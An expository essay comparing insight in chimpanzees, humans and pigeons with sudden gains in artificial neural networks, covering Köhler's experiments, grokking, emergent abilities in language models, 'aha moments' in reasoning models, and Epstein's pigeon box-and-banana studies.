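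Köhler's criterion for insight was that a complete solution should appear "with reference to the whole lay-out of the field". The solution has to come suddenly, and it also has to fit the way the objects are arranged, as Nueva's did when she put the stick behind the fruit.

In Köhler's best-known case, the solution began by chance rather than through insight. Sultan had two hollow sticks, each too short to reach the fruit outside his cage. For over an hour, the most he managed was to push one stick along the ground with the other until it touched the fruit, which he still couldn't pull in. Köhler put a finger into the open end of one stick as a hint, but it didn't help, and he gave up. A keeper who stayed behind reported that Sultan then began to play with the sticks, half turned away from the bars. When he happened to hold them in a line, he pushed the thinner one into the thicker one, jumped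 up and ran to fetch a banana.

Köhler accepted that an accident had helped, but thought that Sultan's later behaviour mattered more. Sultan rejoined the sticks whenever they came apart, and separated them when the long tool got in his way. When Köhler plugged a tube with a block of wood, Sultan first tried to squeeze the thin tube in beside the block, then pulled the block out. When Köhler threw him a thick tube that was closed at both ends, Sultan looked at each end and dropped it without trying to make a join. An ape that had only learned the joining movement would probably have tried it on the closed tube too, so the fact that Sultan didn't try is better evidence of understanding than the speed of his discovery.

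A sudden solution can also cover only part of a task. After much aimless rushing about, Sultan and another chimpanzee, Grande, each abruptly put one box on top of another. But the chimpanzees had little idea how to make a stack stand up, and would move a box from a stable position to an unstable one. Köhler credited them with a genuine solution to the problem of getting higher, but attributed the final arrangement of the boxes to chance and muddling.

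Repetition could even spoil a solution. After about four weeks of experiments with boxes, Sultan dragged a box to the bars when the fruit was outside on the ground, where a box was useless. Köhler wrote that he liked the apes' behaviour less on the tenth or eleventh repetition than on the first or second, although the solution might come faster by then. He thought a quick, practised performance could show less intelligence than the slow one it developed from.

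Köhler's accounts give incomplete histories of the animals. Sultan was already skilled with sticks when the work began, and Köhler knew nothing of the early life of Tschego, an adult female from Cameroon. Nakajima describes later experiments that show why these gaps matter. In 1942 a young chimpanzee that could not rake in food with a stick succeeded after 28 hours of play with sticks. In 1945 four others succeeded after three days of play. They had evidently gained something from the play, though nobody had rewarded them for getting food with a stick. Another researcher objected that maturation mattered more than experience, and that chimpanzees use sticks partly by instinct.

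### Thorpe's definition

In 1956 the British ornithologist William Thorpe gave the definition of insight learning that most animal researchers still use. By his definition, an animal shows insight learning when it suddenly does something new and useful that was "not arrived at by trial behaviour", or when it solves a problem through a "sudden adaptive reorganization of experience". The philosopher Eli Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, notes that Thorpe, like Köhler, cared a good deal about this reorganisation, a shift in how the animal perceives its situation. Thorpe's successors have mostly kept the part they can observe. The psychologist Nathan Emery, for instance, takes the definition to require an action that is spontaneous, new and useful, and that the animal has adapted from similar but untrained earlier behaviour.

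On this reading, researchers establish insight largely by excluding trial and error, so their conclusion depends on how well they know the animal's past. In *Current Understanding of the "Insight" Phenomenon Across Disciplines*, Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg (2021) complain that researchers have at times used insight as a default explanation when they failed to detect gradual learning. That failure is weak evidence of insight if the animal could have learned before anyone was watching.

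### Insight in people

Psychologists who study people usually give them puzzles. In the nine-dot problem, the solver must connect nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, with four straight lines without lifting the pencil. People tend to keep their lines inside the square, where the problem has no solution. One solution starts at the bottom-left dot and runs up the left column to a point one space above it. The second line runs diagonally down through the top-middle and right-middle dots to a point one space to the right of the bottom row. The third runs back along the bottom row to the starting dot, and the last goes diagonally through the centre to the top-right dot.

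Shupe lists three features that psychologists commonly associate with such solutions. The solver often runs out of ideas and reaches an impasse. Restructuring then changes how the solver represents the problem, here by removing the assumption that the lines must stay inside the square. Finally, the answer seems to arrive all at once in an "aha" experience, which brings surprise, pleasure and often certainty.

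The psychologist Karl Duncker used a candle, some matches and a box of tacks to study one cause of impasse. People had to attach the candle to a wall, which they could do by tacking up the empty box as a shelf. Fewer people solved the problem when Duncker first had them use such objects in the ordinary way. He called this effect functional fixedness. Experience can therefore hinder a sudden solution as well as prepare people for one.

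Graham Wallas described a longer sequence in 1926, drawing on the scientist Hermann von Helmholtz's account of how he had his best ideas. A person first investigates the problem (preparation), then puts it aside (incubation), suddenly has an idea (illumination) and checks it (verification). Experiments support the incubation stage. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg report that people who are stuck do better after a break, especially if they spend it on a different, demanding task.

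None of these features is a perfect marker of insight. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg report that insight can occur without an impasse, and sometimes without much emotion. People's own accounts may be part of the difficulty, because they are less likely than eye tracking and brain recordings to reveal an impasse. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg also argue that there are "no insight problems but only insight solutions". One person may suddenly see how to solve the nine-dot problem, another may work it out methodically, and a third may remember it from a book, but all three produce the same drawing.

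### How close solvers feel

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask people about their progress as they work. Every ten or fifteen seconds, solvers rate how close they feel to the answer, from 0 (far away) to 10 (certain they have it). Someone working steadily through a calculation might write 2, 4, 6 and 8 before finishing, while someone who solves a puzzle by insight might write 1, 1, 1 and then 10.

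Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, used ratings of this kind to compare classic insight puzzles with algebra and other step-by-step problems. On the step-by-step problems, people's feeling of warmth tended to rise gradually before they reached the answer. On the insight puzzles, it more often stayed low and then jumped. People's feeling of knowing, their sense beforehand of whether they would solve a problem, predicted their success on the algebra but not on the insight puzzles.

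These ratings measure what solvers know about their own progress. They show that people often cannot tell when an insight is coming, though useful thinking may still be going on before it arrives. The comparison also depended on how the researchers classified the problems. In a later experiment, people tried to work out how magic tricks were done and reported whether each answer had come by insight. Their warmth ratings did not differ between the solutions they called insights and the others. Researchers who identify insights by the pattern of warmth ratings may therefore count different solutions from those who rely on people's own reports.

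The "aha" experience is some evidence that an answer is right. In the experiment with magic tricks, solutions that people attributed to insight were more often correct, and people were more confident in them. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg likewise report that insight tends to go with higher success rates and better memory for the solution.

But people's insights are sometimes wrong. In the same experiment, confidence predicted accuracy less well for insight solutions than for the others. In a later recognition test, people were more likely to repeat a wrong answer if they had reached it by insight. The feeling of insight is therefore some evidence that a solution is correct, but it can also make a mistake harder to give up.

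### Gradual causes of sudden changes

A gradual process can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose an ape's tendency to grab at fruit has a strength of 1, its tendency to poke about with a stick has a strength of 0.5, and it always does whichever is stronger. Each failed grab reduces the strength of grabbing by 10%. After six failures, that strength is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the ape grabs again. After the seventh, it is about 0.48, so the ape picks up the stick. An observer sees seven failures followed by a completely different response, although the only underlying change is a gradual decline in the strength of grabbing.

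The psychologist Robert Epstein, who trained pigeons to solve a version of the box-and-banana problem, proposed a principle of this kind. As Nakajima explains it, when a recently rewarded behaviour no longer brings a reward, older behaviour that was rewarded in similar circumstances tends to return. This could explain why Sultan stopped jumping and turned to the box, but not, by itself, why he moved the box towards the fruit or why Nueva placed the stick behind the bananas. Explaining those actions also requires an appeal to the animal's earlier learning or its grasp of the layout. Köhler's requirement that a solution fit the layout is therefore harder to explain away than his requirement that it be sudden.

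The learning behind a sudden solution may also be invisible. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg point to latent learning, in which an animal or person picks up associations without reward, perhaps through aimless exploration, and shows no sign of them until they become useful. The chimpanzees that played with sticks before the test may be an example. Another proposal is that the brain keeps simplifying its model of a problem during a pause, even without new information. The solver would notice only the result.

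String-pulling shows how an apparently complete solution can be put together one step at a time. When some birds find food hanging from a perch by a string, they pull up a loop of string, hold it down with a foot and repeat until they reach the food. Researchers once took this as a sign of insight, but according to *Animal Cognition* (2013), it may depend on immediate visual feedback rather than planning. Each pull brings the food nearer, which rewards the bird and encourages another pull. A bird that worked this way would not need to have the whole sequence in mind when it began.

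A solver could still come to understand a task gradually or through association. A slow process could give it the abilities that an ability-based account requires, such as coping with a blocked tube, or the representation that a model-based account requires.

Understanding can also grow slowly and visibly. A person who works through an algebra problem line by line, feeling closer to the answer at each step, may understand the solution at least as well as someone who suddenly sees it. Wittgenstein's pupil learned to read, but there was no first word that he really read. Theravada Buddhists have separate terms for sudden and gradual understanding.

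Tschego's behaviour shows how uneven the growth can be. For more than half an hour she failed to use the sticks near the bars of her cage. When some younger apes began to approach the fruit outside, she leapt up, took a stick and pulled the bananas in. The next day she first tried lengths of straw and went back to a stick only after a long time, though by Thorndike's reasoning she should have used one promptly after her first success. When Köhler moved the sticks to the far wall, she fetched a blanket from her den and beat the fruit towards her with it, ignoring sticks that she had looked straight at. He found that inexperienced chimpanzees seldom used a stick if they had to turn away from the fruit to see it. Tschego could use a tool to get food, but at first only under favourable conditions, so neither her sudden success nor her later failures reliably measure her competence.

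### Whether apes and people have the same insight

In 2012, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth pointed out that animals cannot report whether they have an "aha" experience. In a passage that Shupe quotes, she calls this experience "the acid test" of insight in people. Researchers can study animals' behaviour before and after a solution, but they cannot apply this test.

Shupe argues that the problem is more than a missing measurement, because researchers study different things in humans and in animals. Comparing species requires tests of the same capacity in each. Vision meets this condition, even though snakes and people have different eyes. Shupe contrasts it with an invented capacity, "visi-sodic memory", which means vision in humans and memory for past events in other animals. Comparing the two would reveal nothing about either. Shupe thinks insight, as psychologists now use the word,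 has a milder form of the same fault.

For example, a tall person with a recent back injury can no longer stand up straight, and so can't reach the pancake mix on the top shelf. After thinking about what might help, the person fetches a chair, climbs on it and knocks the box down with a walking stick. This solution satisfies Thorpe's definition because it is new and useful, nobody taught it, and the person did not reach it by trying things at random. But a psychologist who studies human insight would call this ordinary reasoning, because the person was never at an impasse, did not have to see the problem in a new way and felt no "aha".

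The two fields also disagree about whether a solution produced by association can be insight. Researchers who study animals generally assume it cannot. Many who study people now think that associations play a large part in insight, since the solver is unaware of the steps that lead to it. If they are right, evidence of association would count against insight in a crow but not in a person.

Some animal performances are hard to explain by association alone. Rooks have dropped stones into a tube of water to raise a floating worm, and orangutans have added water to a tube to bring a peanut within reach. Shupe accepts such cases as good evidence of more than simple association, although other researchers suspect that the sight of the food rising rewards each step. Shupe still thinks that the animals are more like the person with the pancake mix than like someone who suddenly solves the nine-dot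 problem, and that most of them probably don't have an "aha" moment.

Shupe therefore proposes that researchers treat these experiments as studies of means-end reasoning. An animal reasons this way if it takes intermediate steps towards a goal and grasps that they are appropriate because they help achieve it. This reasoning requires means-end understanding, a grasp of which property of an object or action makes it work. Human infants begin to develop means-end reasoning at about six or seven months, so psychologists can compare animals with children who also cannot yet describe their experiences. On this approach, Sultan's rejection of a tube with closed ends matters far more than how suddenly he joined the sticks.

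Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg would rather keep studying insight in animals and borrow methods from human neuroscience. For example, when rats stop exploring and rest, activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, resembles what we would expect if the brain were reorganising its model of the surroundings. Such research might reveal a process that rats and people share, but it would answer Shupe's objection only if researchers also showed that this process produces the performances they call insightful.

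Researchers can test Shupe's proposal through behaviour, but it doesn't solve the problem Thorndike raised. An animal might take the right steps in the right order because of past rewards, without understanding why they work, so a claim of means-end reasoning also needs evidence against that explanation.

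## Sudden gains in artificial networks

Köhler could only guess what Sultan had learned before the tests, and he could not see what changed in Sultan's brain when the chimpanzee found a solution. Researchers who train an artificial neural network can record every example it receives, save copies of it at any stage and study its inner workings. Networks sometimes improve abruptly too, and people have compared these gains to insight. With these records and copies, researchers can investigate whether the network's competence changed suddenly, or only its performance or its score.

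### Grokking

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. A network can reduce the loss by memorising its training examples, so researchers test it on examples held back from training.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables of mathematical operations. One operation was division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 96 is followed by 0. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It trained on half of the table and had to fill in the rest.

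Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all its training examples right. It barely improved on the other half of the table until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right. Power and colleagues named this late improvement "grokking", after a slang word for understanding something deeply. From the outside, the network resembles a pupil who memorizes the answers and later comes to understand the principle.

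In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. Their network learned addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 50 makes 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions and tested it on the rest.

They found that the network adds by rotating around a circle. A simplified version, with the 113 numbers spaced evenly around one circle, works like this:

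1. The network turns each number into an angle, which it represents by a sine and a cosine. Each unit is 1/113 of a full turn, or about 3.19°, so 100 becomes 318.6° and 50 becomes 159.3°.
2. It adds the angles by means of the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines. The sum is 477.9°, which is the same direction as 117.9°.
3. It gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the sum. The angle for 37 is 117.9°, so the difference is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible.

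On this circle the wrong answers 36 and 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as 37. The real network avoids this problem by using five circles at once, on which each unit is a rotation 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. On the first of these, an answer wrong by 1 scores only 0.71. An answer wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 there, but it scores badly on some of the others. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the answer wrong by 8 would total about 1.4.

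The network's performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five rotation frequencies from its output, and improved slightly when they removed everything else. The network therefore depends on this procedure.

The researchers then measured two losses on copies of the network saved earlier in training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it falls as the trigonometric procedure improves. The excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when only those five are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing these five should barely raise the loss of a network that relies on memory.

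For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its performance on both the training and the test questions hardly changed. But the excluded loss rose steadily, which means the network was relying more and more on trigonometry to answer the training questions, and the restricted loss began to fall. The test loss did not drop suddenly until the memorised answers disappeared, between passes 9,400 and 14,000.

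The sudden gain in this network came mainly from removing something that interfered with a procedure the network had already learned. Similarly, the imaginary ape's habit of grabbing fades until poking with a stick becomes the stronger tendency. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change in the network to weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights. Weight decay favours the trigonometric procedure because it solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs.

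Model-based and ability-based accounts of understanding usually agree, but they disagree about the long plateau. Late in the plateau, the network contained most of the right procedure but still failed on new questions. On a model-based account, it already had much of what understanding addition modulo 113 requires, though its performance did not show this. On an ability-based account, it had very little of what understanding requires, because it could not yet answer new questions correctly.

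Nobody could have taken these measurements at the time, because they depend on knowing which five frequencies the finished network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

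### When and why networks grok

The delay depends heavily on the conditions of training. For one operation, Power and colleagues found that when the network was trained on roughly 25% to 30% of the table, each 1% cut in the training data lengthened the typical wait by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, performance on new questions improves at almost the same time as performance on the training set. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks that worked with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from the kind of mathematical task where it was discovered.

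Grokking can occur without a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. In *To Grok Grokking* (January 2026), Xu, Vardi and Safran proved that it occurs in ridge regression, a version that penalises large coefficients. They calculated limits on the length of the delay and showed that training settings can lengthen or remove it. Few people would say that a fitted line has an insight, so a late, sharp improvement on new cases is poor evidence of insight.

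Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because a network in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) grokked without it. The paper concludes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation. In the simpler statistical setting of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), a model can come close to the right value for the relevant feature while leftover contributions from irrelevant features still spoil its answers. This resembles what happened in the addition network, although in the statistical setting, too, it can happen without weight decay.

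However, some internal changes are abrupt. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* also reports work from 2025 on relative flatness, which concerns how little a network's loss changes when its weights change slightly. This property shifted sharply just as the networks began to generalise, and preventing the shift delayed generalisation. Gradual progress in one well-studied network does not establish that every network progresses gradually.

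### Abilities that appear with size

Researchers have also seen jumps when they compare finished language models of different sizes. A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its predictions tend to improve smoothly as the model grows. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to tasks on which progress looked sudden instead. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 family was a prominent example.

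Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, that the answer has L tokens, and that the test gives credit only if every token is right. If mistakes are independent, then

accuracy on whole answers = pᴸ.

For answers of ten tokens this gives:

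| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on whole answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy per token rises by about a quarter, while accuracy on whole answers rises more than eightfold. A still weaker model that got half its tokens right would answer correctly about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it would have a 90% chance of scoring zero and seeming to lack the ability entirely.

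Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden gains could result from how performance is measured, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they took the same outputs and counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. Finally, they produced an apparent jump in networks that reproduced images. These networks got steadily better with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly if an image counted only when its error fell below a chosen cutoff.

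Mistakes are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula still predicts the shape of the curves well. It is less useful for deciding which score is better evidence of competence. A model that always mishandles carrying can get most of the digits in a sum right, and so get a good partial score, without having a correct method for addition. An all-or-nothing score counts that sum as wrong, though it makes progress look more sudden than it is.

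### Jumps that survive rescoring

Later work has found some jumps that are real, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that all of them were illusions. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, so changing the scoring would not enable a network with too few layers to solve it.

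In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that largely failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

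As the networks grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually. Researchers usually train only one network of each size because of the cost, so they could easily see a failure at one size and a success at the next by chance, and report a breakthrough. One change was abrupt, since highly successful networks first appeared at a depth of three layers. But most networks succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so the size at which a single series of models first shows an ability may be a poor guide to the capacity that the ability needs.

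A real jump in score can have little to do with understanding the subject. Zhao and colleagues also studied MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from many academic fields. They scrambled the last part of a small Qwen model in 80 ways and retrained each copy on a mixture of news articles and a few MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The main difference was that the higher-scoring copies had learned to answer in the required format.

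*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their prediction loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Scores on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and C-Eval began to rise only once the loss had fallen below a threshold. The turning point also appeared in the probability that models assigned to the correct option, so it is not just an effect of marking answers right or wrong. It could still reflect models learning how to take a multiple-choice test as well as learning the subjects it covers.

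### "Wait" in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer is correct. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models, R1-Zero, had begun to write things like "Wait... let's re-evaluate" in the middle of a solution. Such words became several times more common during training, and people called this an "aha moment".

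d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such moments systematically. Their definition applies to one problem at one stage of training, and has three parts. At every earlier stage, the model must have usually failed the problem. It must also have seldom changed its approach in the middle of a solution. At the stage in question, solutions that contain a change of approach must be correct more often than the model's solutions overall. The last condition does the work of Köhler's requirement that a solution fit the layout of the problem, but more weakly, because it requires only a higher success rate.

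The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and collected over a million written solutions. The tasks were mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled the changes of approach in the solutions.

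Changes of approach occurred in 6.31% of the solutions, and only 1.79% of the samples met the full definition. The changes did not become more helpful as training went on. The smallest model's solutions were correct 2.6% of the time with a change of approach and 16.4% of the time without one.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the changes came from the Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way. In mathematics, 14% of solutions with a change were correct, compared with 33% of those without. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro adjusted for the difficulty of each problem, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points. In the crosswords, solutions with a change were correct more often, 20% against 10%, but after the same adjustment the difference could easily have been due to chance.

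Even the gap in mathematics does not prove that changing course does harm, because a model is likely to reconsider when its solution is already going badly. But the data are evidence against the idea that these models owed their successes to moments of insight.

Reconsidering did help when the researchers prompted it. They gave each model the same problem again, with an added instruction to reconsider and work step by step. On MATH-500 the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% overall, and the gain was larger where the model had been most uncertain. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right ones became wrong. Some of this improvement may be due to the extra attempt. Still, the model could evidently solve problems that it had failed the first time, and its spontaneous changes of approach did not reliably lead it to the solutions. The gain was only half a point on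 crosswords and practically zero on Rush Hour.

### What the word shows

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without making it write "wait". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from starting models that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote it. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it used "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Of 14 models that developers trained on written-out reasoning from other sources, 13 began using the word. Reinforcement learning often made the word more frequent in models that already used it, so a rise in its use during training does not show that a model has learned to reflect.

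The word "wait" can carry information even if a model inherited it. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving the model OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with a deliberate arithmetic error. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" early in its continuation in 73.7% of the cases with an error and 25.4% of those without. The word was therefore 2.9 times as likely after an error, a likelihood ratio that makes it moderate evidence of a mistake. Before reinforcement learning, the ratio was about 2.4. The word became a somewhat better sign of an error, but the model also wrote it more often when there was no error.

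The timing of the word "wait" is less informative. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability that models assigned to the answer as they wrote, and found that "wait" often appeared close to a jump in that probability. Sometimes the word came before the jump, while the model was still trying alternatives, and sometimes it came afterwards, when the model was only checking a solution it had already reached.

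### Larger models

The smallest model in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's experiments solved about a third of MATH-500, while Qwen3.8-27B, a more recent model that Kou and colleagues tested, solves 96.4%. The weaker model's rates of success and failure may not hold for the stronger one. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested two much more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Both rarely changed approach, and doing so brought no consistent gain, although some of the counts for DeepSeek-R1 were too small to be reliable.

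Internal activity provides better evidence about large models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program to predict a model's final answer from that activity while the model was still writing. Before DeepSeek-R1 began reasoning about one history question, the program correctly predicted which option it would choose with over 90% confidence, yet the model went on to discuss all four options three times. On harder science questions, the answer usually became predictable only as the reasoning progressed.

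In DeepSeek-R1's solutions to MMLU questions, changes of mind, sudden realisations and backtracking were about twice as frequent per step when the final answer was not predictable with high confidence all the way through. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these passages reflect genuine uncertainty. The difference supports that as a tendency, but many such passages also occurred when the answer was predictable with high confidence from the start. The passages also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the predicted answer. They tended to follow a shift on some tests and precede it on others, and the pattern changed with the settings of the analysis.

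Size may also affect what reinforcement learning can produce. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied it to a model with a trillion weights, without giving the model any human-written reasoning to imitate at that stage. They report that it spontaneously began to check its own work and to try several lines of reasoning in parallel. Kou and colleagues trained or traced models of at most 32 billion weights through reinforcement learning, so their results do not rule out such an effect in larger models. But Tang and colleagues describe the first stage of training as amplifying reasoning that the original model already produced with low probability. To show that self-checking was new, they would have to measure how often the model checked its work before training.

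## The pigeon experiments and the recombination of learned steps

Researchers seldom know an animal's history as well as they know a neural network's, but some pigeons at Harvard University are an exception. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, gave the birds a version of the problem that Sultan had solved, with a toy banana out of reach and a box some distance away. Pigeons don't normally push objects towards a target or climb on objects to reach something. A pigeon that does either has almost certainly learned it from its trainers, so the trainers can choose which parts of the solution each bird knows.

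### Training the parts

The trainers first taught a bird to push a cardboard box, 8 cm high, towards a green spot at the foot of the chamber wall. They rewarded it with grain for any push, then for pecking the spot, and then for looking at the spot and pushing the box towards it along a taut wire. Later they removed the wire, increased the distance and kept moving the spot. They also withheld grain for pushing when the spot was absent, until the bird pushed only when it could see the spot. One bird became proficient in a week, and two others took four and eight weeks.

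In other sessions, without the spot, the bird learned to climb onto the box and peck the banana hanging above it. The box was fixed to the floor so the bird could not push it. Finally, the trainers left the bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. Psychologists call this fading of a response that no longer brings a reward extinction.

For the test, the researchers hung the banana 41 cm above the floor near the edge of the chamber, put the box somewhere else and left out the spot. Each of the first three birds stretched up beneath the banana, turned about, and looked back and forth between the banana and the box. Then, rather suddenly, it began to push the box towards the banana, looking at the banana as it went and correcting the box's path. It stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. Epstein (1985) reports in *The Spontaneous Interconnection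 of Three Repertoires* that the three solutions took 49, 67 and 101 seconds. Nobody had ever rewarded these birds for pushing the box towards the banana. People who watched the recordings often asked whether the pigeon had really done that.

A fourth bird with the same training took 24 minutes to solve the problem. The researchers had added 1,000 watts of lighting for the film. They reduced it after 20 minutes, and the bird solved the problem just under four minutes later. Anyone who had stopped the test early would have wrongly concluded that the bird couldn't solve it.

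### Birds with a part missing

Seven other pigeons had different training, which shows what each part contributed.

| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards the spot; climb and peck; jumping extinguished | 4 | All solved it, three of them in under two minutes |
| The same, but jumping not extinguished | 1 | Solved it in about 7 minutes |
| Push aimlessly; climb and peck; jumping extinguished | 2 | One reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
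| Climb and peck, but never push; jumping extinguished | 2 | Neither pushed the box |
| Peck the banana, but never climb; jumping extinguished | 2 | Neither climbed, even with the box directly below the banana |

The bird that could still jump and fly at the banana did so for several minutes before it turned to the box, much as Köhler's chimpanzees had. The birds that had learned only aimless pushing pushed the box around much of the floor and rarely looked up.

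Nine of the birds could climb and peck and faced a box in the wrong place. All five that had learned to push towards a target reached the banana, compared with one of the other four. The groups are very small, but if that training had made no difference, all three failures would fall among those four birds only about once in 21 times. The one bird of the four that succeeded was slow, and it did so when it happened to stop pushing in a suitable place.

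### A moment-to-moment explanation

Epstein and colleagues explained the fast solutions by a series of ordinary learning processes:

1. The bird sees both the banana and the box, and it has learned to respond to each. The responses compete, so it looks back and forth.
2. Its attempts to reach the banana soon fade because of the recent extinction.
3. It turns more squarely towards the box. This looks much like the scene in which pushing used to bring grain, so the bird starts to push.
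4. It pushes towards the banana because it has generalised, responding to the banana as it learned to respond to the spot.
5. The pushing eventually puts the box under the banana. In training, the bird climbed and pecked whenever it saw this arrangement, so it now stops pushing, climbs and pecks.

The last step is an example of automatic chaining, in which one response changes the animal's surroundings and the change sets off the next response. The bird does not need to foresee the end of the sequence when it begins. Nakajima reports that the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who taught Epstein, defined solving a problem as making a response that changes the situation so that another, strong response can occur. By that definition, a bird that moves the box under the banana and can then peck it has solved the problem, whether or not it understands why the box helps.

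The explanation is weakest on the direction in which the birds pushed the box. Epstein and colleagues admitted that the reason for it was "unclear and still under investigation". This gap matters because understanding what the box is for could affect where a bird pushes it. The birds had learned not to push when the spot was absent, so facing the box should not have been enough to start them pushing. The banana must somehow have taken the spot's place, although a yellow object overhead looks little like a green disc near the floor.

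Epstein and colleagues suspected that the birds treated the spot and the banana alike because both had helped them to earn grain. In a pilot study, two pigeons that had learned to push the box towards the spot, but never to peck the banana, did not push the box towards the banana. They did so after the trainers had rewarded them for pecking it. Epstein adds that each bird stopped near the banana and did not climb. Directed pushing is therefore weak evidence that a pigeon knows what the box is for, since it may push the box to the banana and then not use it. But the pilot included only two birds, and it does not explain exactly how they came to treat the banana as a target. Another proposal was that the tendency to peck at the banana strengthened any pushes that happened to go in its direction.

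### Three and four separate behaviours

In the 1984 experiment the birds learned climbing and pecking together, so they had already seen the box under the banana. Epstein next taught one pigeon separately to push a box towards the spot, to climb onto a box with nothing above it, and to peck a banana within reach. The training took 28 hours over 11 weeks.

This bird reached the banana in about a minute, but less gracefully. It had the box near the banana after 34 seconds, then nudged the box back and forth for nearly 18 seconds. It climbed up facing away from the banana, made a preening movement, stumbled, flapped its wings, turned round and pecked.

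According to Epstein, the banana served as the target for pushing, so whenever the box went past the banana, the bird pushed it back. Pushing brought no grain, and the bird gradually stopped doing it while the box was still close to the banana. The bird then went back to climbing, which had brought grain before. Once on the box, it happened to turn, and the sight of a banana within reach set off the peck. In Epstein's view, the bird did not climb "in order to" peck.

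In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) added a fourth behaviour, opening a door. In the test, the box stood behind a closed transparent door on the far side of the chamber from the banana. The pigeon pecked the door open and kept pecking it for a while after it was open. After 107 seconds it began to push the box out. Halfway across the chamber it climbed onto the box and stretched towards the banana, which was still out of reach. It got down, pecked the door again, climbed up and stretched once more, and then pushed the box the rest of the way. It pecked the banana after 237 seconds.

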